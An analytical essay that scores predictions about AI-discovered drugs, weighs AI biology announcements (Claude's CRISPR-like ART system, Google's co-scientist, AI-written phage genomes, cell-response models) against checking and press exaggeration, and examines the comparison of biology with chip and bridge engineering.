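Zasocitinib is the furthest along. Takeda, which bought the drug from Nimbus for $4 billion, announced in September 2026 that the FDA had accepted its application under priority review, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In a third trial, more than 35% of patients had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate among those taking Sotyktu. The base rate of approval at this stage is 91%, and zasocitinib's chance is probably higher given these strong results.

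Rentosertib is the better test of what AI can do, because its developers used AI to choose the target as well as the molecule. It is being tested against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. In a 12-week phase 2 trial with 71 participants, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on a placebo. The results are promising, but the trial was small and short, and only some patients received the highest dose.

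In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave rentosertib to the first patient in its phase 3 trial, which is expected to enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China. Patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the main measure is how quickly their lung function declines. No regulator has approved rentosertib.

Insilico calls this the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Generate:Biomedicines, an American company, could dispute that because it started a phase 3 trial of GB-0895, an asthma antibody it engineered with AI, in December 2025. It plans to enrol about 1,600 patients across that trial and a second one.

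If the usual rates apply, rentosertib and GB-0895 each have about a 52% chance of approval. If their outcomes are also independent, the chance that at least one is approved is about 77%. Approval typically comes about 4.6 years after phase 3 begins, which would be mid-2030 for GB-0895 and early 2031 for rentosertib.

Rentosertib and zasocitinib might not count towards the LEAP panel's forecasts of drug sales, which covered only drugs discovered with AI methods from after 2022. Companies designed both molecules before then or very soon after. If they are excluded, the experts' median forecast of 5% of sales in 2030 looks much too high, because a drug designed with newer methods would have to get through trials unusually fast to be on sale by then.

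### Dated predictions and their results

Few people in the industry state probabilities, but some give deadlines. The table compares their predictions with what had happened by October 2026. The predictions about Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, come from IntuitionLabs. Those from around the end of 2025 come from Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising*. The forecast of more drug programmes comes from the investment bank TD Cowen's survey of 80 industry insiders, described in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development*.

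| Date of prediction | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Demis Hassabis: Isomorphic Labs will have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2025 | Hassabis: the end of disease is within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so" | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| Around the end of 2025 | Quartz: rentosertib is "likely to enter a Phase 3 clinical trial in the next 18 months" | Mid-2027 | Came true in 2026 |
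| Around the end of 2025 | Diogo Rau of Eli Lilly: an AI-discovered drug could reach the market | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Around the end of 2025 | Three-quarters of drug industry workers in a survey: AI will transform drug discovery | 2030 | Not yet due |
| January 2026 | Hassabis: Isomorphic Labs expects its first clinical trials | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
| June 2026 | Takeda: it will begin to file for approval of zasocitinib this fiscal year | March 2027 | Came true by September 2026 |
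| July 2026 | TD Cowen survey: the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% | 2029 to 2031 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | Zuojun Xu, who leads the rentosertib trial: three to four years from the start of phase 3 to approval, under favourable conditions | 2029 to 2030 | Not yet due |

Only three of the nine predictions have been settled. Two came true and one failed, which is far too few to tell whether the industry's predictions are biased. The two that came true were also fairly easy, because rentosertib had finished phase 2 with good results and Takeda already had its phase 3 data, so each company mainly had to take the next step. Isomorphic had not disclosed a drug candidate when Hassabis made his first prediction, and it still hadn't by the end of July 2026, although it had raised another $2.1 billion in May.

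Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, made his remark about the end of disease on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The remark is hard to score because he didn't say which diseases would have to disappear or whether controlling a disease would count as curing it. Taken literally, it is very unlikely to come true. A drug approved in 2035 after the average time in trials would have entered phase 1 around the end of 2024, so most of the necessary cures would already have to be in human trials. Unless trials become several times faster, drugs that AI has yet to design won't make much difference by 2035.

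Rau's prediction is much more modest, and whether it comes true will probably depend on what counts as "AI-discovered". If zasocitinib counts, an AI-discovered drug will very likely be on the market in 2027. If it doesn't, the prediction depends mostly on rentosertib and GB-0895, and at the usual pace only GB-0895 would reach the market by the end of 2030. Rentosertib could make it in time on Xu's schedule, but because its phase 3 trial is entirely in China, Chinese regulators may approve it well before the FDA does.

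The same problem affects a forecast by Raminderpal Singh, an industry commentator quoted by IntuitionLabs. In February 2026 he wrote that the most important development of the year would be phase 3 results showing whether AI can deliver drugs that work. Zasocitinib's excellent results against Sotyktu came out in June. If zasocitinib is excluded, the kind of result Singh had in mind has not yet appeared, because rentosertib's first phase 3 patient didn't receive a dose until September.

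## Announced AI discoveries and what checking showed

Predictions about drugs take years to settle, while AI discoveries make news the day they are announced. These announcements probably shape people's expectations more than trial results do, but they are harder to score because nobody wrote down beforehand what would count as success. In three of the four cases below, the result was real but narrower than the headlines. In the fourth, AI models predicted experimental results no better than simple arithmetic did.

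### An enzyme system in viruses

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system, which Anthropic named ART, has three parts: a gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and a long run of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

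Anthropic's researchers chose the type of enzyme and asked Claude to look for new examples in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 949 sessions of AI agents then ran for 21.5 hours without human input. They collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent found the CRISPR-like system, ART, after departing from the planned search to read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It noticed a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

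Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features someone chose in advance, so they miss other kinds of oddities. A human expert can notice these but can't read billions of sequences.

Part of the system was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described a reverse transcriptase of this kind, and a stretch of non-coding DNA next to it, in a phage called MarsHill. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the enzyme was known. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and the partner gene as parts of one system.

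People did all the laboratory work. They first reanalysed another group's data from infected bacteria, published in 2022, and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules, which made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and again found small RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, called the results very interesting but said they "don't demonstrate gene editing".

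A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same system, and told CNN it was "essentially the same finding". In *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, he said that his group had studied the system for four years and had shared its results with Claude during that time. Anthropic denied that Claude's finding came from the group's work.

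If Mestre is right about the overlap, Claude was not the first to notice the system, although Anthropic was the first to publish. It is harder to establish whether Claude also benefited from his conversations. The session record shows that the agent found the repeats by looking at DNA, and Yoon and colleagues traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences, which is some evidence against copying. But training on Mestre's conversations might have made the model more likely to look in that spot or to report the repeats, and the record would look much the same. An independent check of the training data could settle the question, but it would need Anthropic's permission.

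If there was no leak, AI agents found in a day something that a specialist group had thought interesting enough to study for years. That counts in AI's favour, even though Claude cannot claim to be first. Comparing 21 hours with four years would still be misleading, because the Copenhagen group presumably spent most of that time on work other than spotting the repeats. Anthropic itself estimates that the search would have taken an experienced scientist weeks to months.

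The case shows that AI agents given one-line instructions can find an unusual pattern in a huge database, and that this pattern produces distinct RNAs in living cells.

### A hypothesis that scientists had already confirmed

In February 2025 Google introduced an "AI co-scientist", a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its best-known result concerned the spread of antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria inside the shells of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to know how the same pieces end up in many different species when most phages can infect only a few. They concluded that the pieces borrow tails from a variety of phages. The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, so a piece that can use many kinds of tail can reach many kinds of bacteria.

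The team had confirmed this in the laboratory but not yet published it when the co-scientist, after two days, proposed it as its top hypothesis. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not. The story spread under headlines such as Slashdot's *Google's AI Co-Scientist Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days*.

Penadés asked the AI a question he already knew the answer to. He explains in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that his team realised it needed to give the system the same questions the team had already explored. This was a sensible way to test the tool because the team could check the answer at once, but it means the AI did not solve an open problem.

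The AI also had more help than the first reports suggested. In 2023 Penadés and his colleagues had published a paper on how these pieces of DNA spread by stealing phage tails, and the material given to the co-scientist included that paper. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) repeats the criticism that the BBC's coverage left this out. Penadés told New Scientist that everything was already published, "but in different bits".

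The 2023 paper contained only part of the answer. The team then thought that the pieces could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and later learned that they can also pick up loose tails outside it. The AI may have succeeded because it overlooked the restriction that had held the humans back. One question is not enough to tell whether this was an advantage of lacking a specialist's assumptions or a lucky oversight, because a system that ignores restrictions will also propose many impossible things.

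"Ten years against two days" is also a poor comparison because Google's timeline counts the years the scientists spent developing and testing the hypothesis, while the AI only proposed it. Penadés thinks having the hypothesis at the start would have saved his team years, which is plausible, but they would still have had to do the experiments.

*Sparks of original thought* quotes Penadés as saying that the AI offered four other hypotheses, that all of them made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. That hypothesis may be more informative than the better-known part of the result. Nobody knew the answer in advance, so it was a fairer test of whether the AI can contribute something new. But a hypothesis can still be false even if an expert finds it sensible.

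Google also reported experiments on cancer and liver disease. The AI listed existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. Scientists reviewed the list and chose some to test, and these inhibited cancer cells in a dish. Drugs aimed at targets the AI had suggested for liver scarring reduced scarring in small lumps of laboratory-grown liver tissue. ArnoldIT relays the objection that researchers had already studied those drugs for liver scarring.

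The Imperial case showed that a language model system, given the right papers, can combine them into a specific hypothesis that turns out to be correct. Nobody yet knows how often it does so. Google DeepMind (2026) published its latest research on the system in *Nature* in May and began offering the system to individual researchers. If those researchers record the results for the hypotheses they test, including the wrong ones, it will eventually be possible to calculate a success rate.

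### Bacteriophage genomes

The physical evidence is much stronger for AI-written phage genomes. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King and colleagues wrote complete phage genomes using Evo, a family of models trained on DNA sequences much as a chatbot is trained on text. They picked 302 designs from a larger pool, managed to assemble 285 of them, and found that 16 produced working phages that infect *E. coli*. Some of the 16 outgrew the natural phage used as the template. *Science* published the work in late summer 2026.

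King and colleagues reported how many designs failed, so readers can calculate that about 5% worked. The AI wrote the sequences, while people chose the template, set the criteria for selecting designs, built the DNA and tested it.

The template was ΦX174, one of the most thoroughly studied viruses. The blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in phages, answers "not really" in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026). The blogger compares the model to one that has read many copies of a famous poem and, given the opening line, produces a slightly altered version without having learned how to write poetry.

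The comparison is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it makes the result sound easier than it was. The most unusual of the working phages differed from its closest known natural relative at 392 positions, about 7% of the genome. If each random change had only a 2% chance of killing the phage, the chance of surviving 392 of them would be 0.98³⁹², or less than one in 2,000. About one in 20 of the model's designs worked, so it must have learned a good deal about which changes a phage can tolerate. The calculation somewhat overstates what the model learned, because it could have copied many of the changes from related phages in which they were known to work.

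This is far from designing an organism freely. ΦX174 has 11 genes and 5,386 letters of DNA, while *E. coli*, a simple bacterium, has about 4.6 million letters. A phage also doesn't have to feed itself, grow or divide, because the infected cell supplies the machinery. The designs all followed the general layout of the template, so the experiment provides no evidence that a model could produce a working virus without a close natural example. Since 95% of designs failed even with a template, the success rate for something several hundred times longer might be close to zero.

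The case shows that a model can write a complete, working genome for a very small virus when it has a natural one to imitate. Many people would have doubted that before 2025, so a sceptic who dismisses it as hype is also mistaken.

### Predicting how cells respond to gene changes

Biologists often switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so a model that could predict the results would save a lot of work. Several groups trained large AI models, sometimes called "virtual cells", on measurements from millions of individual cells and reported that the models could predict these changes.

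In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven of these models against methods simple enough to work out by hand. The task was to predict measurements that the models had not seen, from physical experiments that other researchers had already done.

One test used human cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models could learn from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the effects of the other half. The simple method added the effects of the two single changes. If raising gene A's activity increases the activity of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and raising gene B's increases it by 3, the predicted increase from raising both is 5. Every AI model had a larger error than this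 method.

Adding up the separate effects of two changes can't reveal an interaction, in which the two together do something that neither would lead you to expect. None of the AI models found interactions better than a method that always predicts no change, even though interactions are the main reason to test pairs and are where a more complex model ought to help. In a second test, on genes that were never altered in the training data, none of the models consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average of all the changes in that data.

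Earlier studies reported success partly because of how they measured it. If 200 out of 20,000 genes respond to a change, a model that predicts no response is right about 99% of the genes. Its predictions will also correlate closely with the measurements, because genes that are normally very active mostly stay very active. A high score on either measure therefore doesn't show that a model can predict responses unless it beats the score of a trivial method like this one.

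Other researchers think the comparison was too harsh. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), Miller, Mejia and colleagues argue that many common error measures give good and useless predictions nearly the same score. When they used measures that give more weight to the genes that respond to a particular change, AI models did beat the average. They work at Shift Bioscience, a company that uses such models, but their argument is good. If most gene changes put cells under stress, the average captures the stress response and gets a low error, but it doesn't show how the effects of changing each gene differ, which a biologist needs to know when deciding which gene to study next.

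*Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State* (2025), by Adduri and colleagues at the Arc Institute, reports that a newer model, State, trained on more than 100 million experimentally altered cells, beats simple methods. State's main task is to predict how a change will affect one type of cell, using data on the same change in other types. That is useful, but easier than predicting the effect of a change that nobody has made.

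It seems likely that AI now predicts some aspects of cell responses better than simple methods do, and that the first models did not do so reliably. "AI can simulate a cell" is not a reasonable description of either the early models or the current ones. The 2025 comparison showed that training on huge numbers of undisturbed cells gave little advantage on this task, while data from cells whose genes researchers had changed helped more. If that holds, progress will depend partly on how fast laboratories can produce such data.

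### What the announcements left out

Announcements most often omit the number of attempts. Anthropic publicised one of the 19 reports that its agents filed, and readers can't tell how many of the other 18 would have held up under close checking. Google's story about resistance concerned a single question. Even companies can report failures, however. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives results for 15 target proteins that its models designed new proteins to bind. Two versions of Claude had overall success rates above 20%, but the rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%.

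That range is more useful than the average. Ten designs with a 20% chance each have an 89% chance of producing at least one success, but if the true rate for a target is close to zero, all ten will almost certainly fail. According to the announcement, researchers also commonly use most of these targets to test design methods, so success on these familiar proteins may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

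Unreported attempts also make it hard to judge progress from the news. Suppose 100 laboratories use AI tools and each has a 5% chance of a result worth announcing in a given year, so about five announcements appear. That number would rise to about ten if better tools doubled the chance to 10%, or if another 100 laboratories started using the same tools. A forecaster who sees only the announcements can't tell whether the AI improved or more laboratories tried it.

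All scientists build on published work, so help from it is not a flaw in itself, but it matters for what people infer from the result. If the co-scientist could find the answer only because Penadés had already published most of the pieces, it will be fastest in fields where scientists have recently been active and much less useful in others. Someone who read that it "solved" the problem would expect it to do equally well in any field.

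People can also mistake a computer score for a biological result. The cell models are the clearest example, because their high correlation with measurements made them seem able to replace experiments. In the subtler case of ART, Anthropic did carry out a physical test, but only of whether the repeats produce RNA. Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* treats that test as laboratory validation of the whole system.

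Three of the four results also each come from essentially one team with one set of materials. King and colleagues worked from one template, Penadés's group tested the co-scientist on the group's own subject, and no outside laboratory appears to have repeated the ART experiments yet. In the fourth study, the comparison of cell models, researchers used several datasets to test seven models that they had not built. This study was the most general of the four, and its results were the least favorable to AI. It is only one example, but it fits the usual pattern that methods perform worse on cases their inventors did not choose.

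### Exaggeration in press releases and news

The claims about ART became stronger as they moved away from the data.

| Source | How it describes ART |
|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues' preprint | Findings "suggesting an RT system directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs" |
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the UN | "Preliminary", but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism" |
| Financial Express headline | "New gene-editing tool" |

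Amodei himself raised the possibility of gene editing at the UN, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. He hedged and mentioned that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system. However, the paper released that day had not shown the enzyme to be active. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, according to Scripps News.

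In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues looked for three kinds of exaggeration in press releases and news stories about health research. They compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories that followed.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the press release did | News stories containing it, if the press release did not |
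|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers that went beyond the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause where the paper found only a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists therefore added some exaggeration, but much more of it was already in the press releases universities sent them. The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggerated stories, because some findings may be ones that anyone writing about them is tempted to exaggerate. But the difference between 86% and 10% is hard to explain that way alone.

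Exaggeration sometimes starts with the scientists. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012), Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues examined 70 press releases about medical trials for "spin", meaning wording that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results justify. They found it in 47% of the press releases and in the conclusions of 40% of the papers' abstracts. Spin in the abstract was the main predictor of spin in the press release, so checking a news story against the abstract won't always reveal the exaggeration.

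None of these studies was about AI, and the press releases came mostly from universities and journals. An AI company's announcement might be less accurate, because the company sells the tool that made the discovery and often publishes the paper itself, without outside review. But AI announcements attract many expert critics within days, as Anthropic found, while few people check a university's press release about diet. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

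Corrections can also go too far. A comment titled "yet another AI lie" on Slashdot's story about the co-scientist quoted New Scientist's report that the AI had been given the 2023 paper. That report undermines the claim that AI solved a ten-year problem in two days. But Penadés, who had the most reason to feel robbed of credit, continued to say that the tool would have saved his team years. People who learn only that a claim was exaggerated may conclude that it had no basis, and then underestimate the next model.

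Press offices seem to gain little from exaggerating. Sumner and colleagues found no sign that exaggerated press releases got more coverage. In a later experiment, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues edited some of 312 press releases so that the headline and main claim matched the strength of the evidence. Accurate press releases tended to lead to more accurate headlines, and they got no less coverage. The difference in headline accuracy was small when the researchers compared the groups as originally assigned, partly because press offices did not always keep the edits. These findings may not apply to a company whose announcement can move share prices, since it may want more than news coverage.

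## The comparison of biology with manufacturing

People may also expect too much of AI in biology because they compare biology with manufacturing. According to the newsletter The Century of Biology, Boeing designed its 777 airliner entirely on computers and didn't need an expensive physical mock-up to work out the problems. Engineers describe a computer chip in a specialised language, software turns the description into a circuit, and a factory makes it. People who compare biology with these examples may reason that if AI can design a protein and a company can make the DNA for it, better software should quickly lead to working medicines.

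The argument has some merit, because researchers can order a DNA sequence from a supplier and receive the physical molecule. Better design software leads directly to better products when a factory can make anything and whatever it makes works as designed, because good designs are then the only thing in short supply. But in biology, a lot can go wrong between the arrival of the DNA and a working medicine.

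The technology publication Core Memory recently applied the comparison to companies, writing that "Pharma is slow; AI labs are fast". It reports that Anthropic paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old company with fewer than ten employees and no wet lab. Anthropic may mainly have wanted the staff, but the price shows how much a biology company without a lab can now be worth.

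### Andy Grove and Derek Lowe

Andy Grove, a former chief executive of the chip maker Intel, made the best-known comparison between chips and drugs in 2007. *A Research Revolution* (Begley, 2007) reports that the number of transistors on a chip rose from about 1,000 to almost 10 billion during his time at Intel. Over the same period, the standard treatment for Parkinson's disease, which Grove had, remained L-dopa.

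Grove thought chips had improved faster because engineers learned faster. Fierce Biotech's *Healthcare still has much to learn from IT* explains his idea of a "knowledge turn", the time it takes to test a hypothesis, assess the results and form a new hypothesis. Intel tried each new idea on a test chip and soon knew whether to continue. Grove estimated that a cancer researcher might complete only two or three turns in a career. He wanted much more spending on biomarkers, which are measurements, such as blood tests, that can show early whether a treatment is working. He acknowledged that humans are far more complex than silicon and that safety and ethics limit what researchers can do.

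If Grove was right, testing is the slow step in developing drugs, and an AI that only improves designs would not speed it up. He did not claim that better design software would quickly produce drugs. His argument is a reason to expect less from AI that designs molecules and more from AI that finds reliable biomarkers.

He also criticised the way drug companies deal with failure. According to Begley's *Andy Grove where are the cures*, Intel's engineers studied faulty chips to find out what had gone wrong, whereas drug companies tend to abandon a drug that fails in trials, even though it may have helped some patients. Learning from a failed trial is difficult because a useless drug will also seem to help some patients by chance. If researchers divide the patients in a trial of a useless drug into 20 groups, each with an independent 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that the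 drug will appear to work in at least one group. To check such a result, a drug company has to run another trial, which is harder than testing more chips for a suspected fault.

Grove also complained that no drug executive ever promises a particular drug by the end of the year. Some executives now set such deadlines, but Isomorphic Labs missed the one Demis Hassabis set, so a lack of deadlines was probably not the main problem.

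Derek Lowe, a commentator on the drug industry, replied that medical research is harder than chip research, partly because "we didn't build" living things. People understand chips because they built them from the ground up, but life had evolved for billions of years before anyone studied it. In *How to Engineer Biology*, Pande (2018) takes Lowe to mean that any attempt to engineer biology is bound to fail. The passages Pande quotes support only the weaker claim that engineering biology is much harder than engineering chips.

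The blog post *Why was Andrew Grove speaking at the Society for Neuroscience?* (2007) makes a different objection, that the contrast between L-dopa and transistor counts is unfair. Intel replaced its old 8088 chips with new models rather than turning them into modern processors, but doctors have to repair the brain a patient already has.

### Standard parts and bridges

If biology is hard because nobody built it, one solution is to build biological systems from parts that people do understand, as the bioengineer Drew Endy proposed in *Foundations for engineering biology* (2005). He gives the example of a ring oscillator, a circuit that switches on and off in a regular rhythm. Two leading biophysicists needed at least a year to build the first one out of genes, while a competent electrical engineering student could build many electronic ones in under an hour. Endy accepted that biology might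 be too complex to engineer reliably, but he thought it might also be hard because nobody had yet invented the right tools. He thought the way to find out was to try to engineer it.

Endy's plan borrowed three ideas from other kinds of engineering. Standardisation would give each biological part a published specification. Decoupling would let some people design DNA while others made it, much as architects leave construction to builders. Abstraction would let someone use a part without knowing how it works inside. Endy said these ideas might be wrong and invited people to suggest others.

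*Engineering Life*, a Scientific American article by Endy and eight other scientists, uses chip manufacturing as a model for genetic engineering. Before 1957, technicians made circuits by wiring transistors one at a time. A new process then let factories produce whole circuits at once, and engineers began to use libraries of ready-made designs. The nine scientists thought genetic engineers were still at the hand-wiring stage. Endy and his colleagues had already started a library of more than 1,000 standard genetic parts, which they called BioBricks. The nine had a financial interest in the idea, because all of them advised Codon Devices, a company that aimed to apply engineering principles to biology.

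Endy predicted that within five years, given enough investment and technical progress, high school students with no training in biology would be able to design a system of several dozen standard parts, order the DNA and show that it worked, all within weeks. Five years later, Kwok (2010) described five challenges the field still faced. According to The Century of Biology, published years after that, new cell designs often take years of tinkering and never work the first time. Students can order DNA, as Endy expected, but the rest of his forecast seems to have failed. It is hard to be certain because the forecast was conditional on enough investment.

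Pande, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, writes that "we design bridges, but we discover drugs", and that billion-dollar bridges rarely fail while billion-dollar drugs routinely do. He thinks that modular parts, reproducible experiments and steady improvement can make biology more like bridge-building. One of his examples is CAR-T therapy, in which researchers combine two protein modules to make a patient's immune cells attack cancer. It is a good example because doctors treat patients with it.

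He says that thousandfold falls in the cost of computing and genomics over a decade came from improvements of only 30% a year. But improving by 30% a year for ten years gives a factor of about 14, and a factor of 1,000 requires doubling every year. The mistake makes enormous progress seem to need only modest annual gains.

Bridges also have the advantage that most new ones solve a problem engineers have solved many times before, while a new drug is usually for a disease that existing drugs don't treat well. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* notes that cheap generic medicines now make up over 90% of US prescriptions, which pushes research money towards diseases where past research has been less successful. The closest equivalent of a new bridge may be a new batch of an old generic drug, which also rarely fails.

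### Testing the assumptions

Better software leads quickly to working products only if engineers know what each part does, the parts behave the same way when combined, and the factory makes what the designer specified. Tests also have to be quick and decisive, engineers have to be able to trace faults, and the product must not change after it leaves the factory. Some of these conditions hold much better in biology than others.

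Even the simplest cells contain many parts that nobody understands. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute described a bacterial genome they had reduced to the genes essential for life. They didn't know what 149 of its 473 genes did. The Century of Biology says that the number of truly unknown genes may since have fallen to about 80, which is still one in six. Chip designers don't have to rely on dozens of essential components whose function they don't know.

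Biological parts with a known function can behave differently in combination. To make a protein, a cell copies the gene into RNA, and its protein-making machinery then attaches to a short stretch of the RNA called a ribosome binding site. Endy explains that the RNA can fold so that the part copied from the gene covers this site. The same site may therefore be strong in front of one gene and weak in front of another. Porcar, Danchin and de Lorenzo say that the tuning of genetic devices generally depends on context, which makes parts harder to reuse.

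These problems compound as parts are added. Suppose a system has 36 parts in a row and each of the 35 junctions between them has a 90% chance of working as expected. The chance that all 35 work is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. Real junctions aren't independent, and engineers can repair a bad one, but the calculation suggests why Endy's students would have struggled with several dozen parts even if most combinations worked.

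The assumption that the product matches the design holds quite well for DNA. Scientific American gives an error rate of about one letter in 100 for the basic chemical method of making DNA. At that rate, only about one in 3.5 million copies of a 1,500-letter gene would be perfect. Researchers had already reached one error in 10,000 letters with an error-correction method borrowed from living cells, and at that rate about 86% of copies would be perfect.

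But DNA that matches its design can still fail to do what the designer wanted. Most of the AI-written phage genomes that King and colleagues built failed in this way.

Tests in biology range from very fast to very slow. The Century of Biology describes a team at Rice University that screened more than 100,000 versions of a genetic circuit in one experiment. The circuit turned on a gene for a glowing protein, so the team could see whether it worked. Advanced Alzheimer's disease has no equivalent test. The OECD report says researchers lack laboratory models that predict what will happen in patients with such diseases, so they have to run human trials to find the few ideas that work. Most drugs that reach phase 2 go no further, often after years of encouraging laboratory results.

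Faults are also harder to trace in biology than in a chip factory. Grove told Begley that Intel at first couldn't make a device the same way twice in a row, and that he earned his reputation on a team that worked out why. When BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed to reduce itching enough, the cause could have been the wrong target, too low a dose or the wrong patients, and the company couldn't examine the patients as thoroughly as engineers can examine a faulty chip.

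Unlike aeroplanes, living products copy themselves, sometimes with mistakes. Making a drug or a fuel uses up a cell's resources, so a mutant that stops making it often grows faster. Suppose one cell in a million has stopped and grows 10% faster than the others. Half of the cells will be mutants after about 200 generations, or about four days for bacteria that divide every half hour. Endy said in 2005 that past engineering offered little guidance on evolution. As a fallback, he suggested building disposable biological systems that don't reproduce.

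AI could help with some of these problems. A model trained on measurements from 100,000 circuits might predict which combinations will work, even if nobody understands why. It might also suggest what the unknown genes do. In both cases, AI would be useful because it copes with the messiness of biology, without making biology any more like manufacturing. So even if the comparison is wrong, it doesn't follow that AI will achieve little. But better predictions won't stop cells from evolving or make a slow disease show the effect of a drug any sooner.

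### Ginkgo and Zymergen

Gude (2025), in *Synthetic biology in the era of AI*, says that two American companies, Ginkgo and Zymergen, persuaded investors that engineering cells could be as predictable and scalable as writing software. Ginkgo called itself a foundry, the chip industry's word for a factory that makes other companies' designs, and offered to program cells for products from biofuels to flavours. Zymergen promised new materials through machine learning and automation. Gude, who has worked in the field since 2016, says that the companies promised too much and that investors lost trust in the whole industry, and he blames the belief that DNA is a programming language.

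The companies' troubles are weaker evidence against the comparison than Gude suggests, because companies with good technology also fail. Gude's first project was to make bacteria produce an ingredient of nylon. Such a project can fail for a biological reason, because the bacteria don't produce enough. It can also fail when they produce plenty, if oil refineries can make the same chemical more cheaply, which is a commercial reason that has nothing to do with whether cells are like software.

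To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often the companies' cells met their technical targets and how many more rounds of redesign they needed than planned. Gude doesn't give these figures. He also works for Phenotypeca, which he says improves yeast partly through breeding, so he may be inclined to think that pure engineering was the wrong approach.

The comparison could also have caused a business failure indirectly. A chip foundry is profitable because it makes thousands of different designs with the same expensive equipment and process. If each new microbe needs its own methods, a biological foundry has the same high fixed costs but saves much less on each project. A company that believed the comparison would build too large a factory too early, and its accounts would show an ordinary problem of high costs and low revenue. This seems the most plausible link between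 the comparison and the companies' difficulties, but confirming it would require their internal project records.

### Where the comparison works

The technologies for reading and writing DNA improved at least as fast as computer chips. Endy reported that the capacity to make DNA had doubled about every 18 months for ten years, a roughly hundredfold increase, and that the price of long pieces had halved in each of the previous three years. Pande says that the cost of genomics fell more than a millionfold in two decades. Moore's Law for chips, usually stated as a doubling every two years, gives a factor of only about 1,000 over the same period. Someone who predicted in 2000 that DNA sequencing would improve at the same rate as chips would therefore have underestimated its progress.

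The same forecaster would have been badly wrong to expect the huge fall in sequencing costs to bring a similar improvement in the productivity of drug research. In Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell exponentially from 1950 to 2010 and has been roughly flat since. Cheap sequencing may still have helped, since the trend could have been worse without it.

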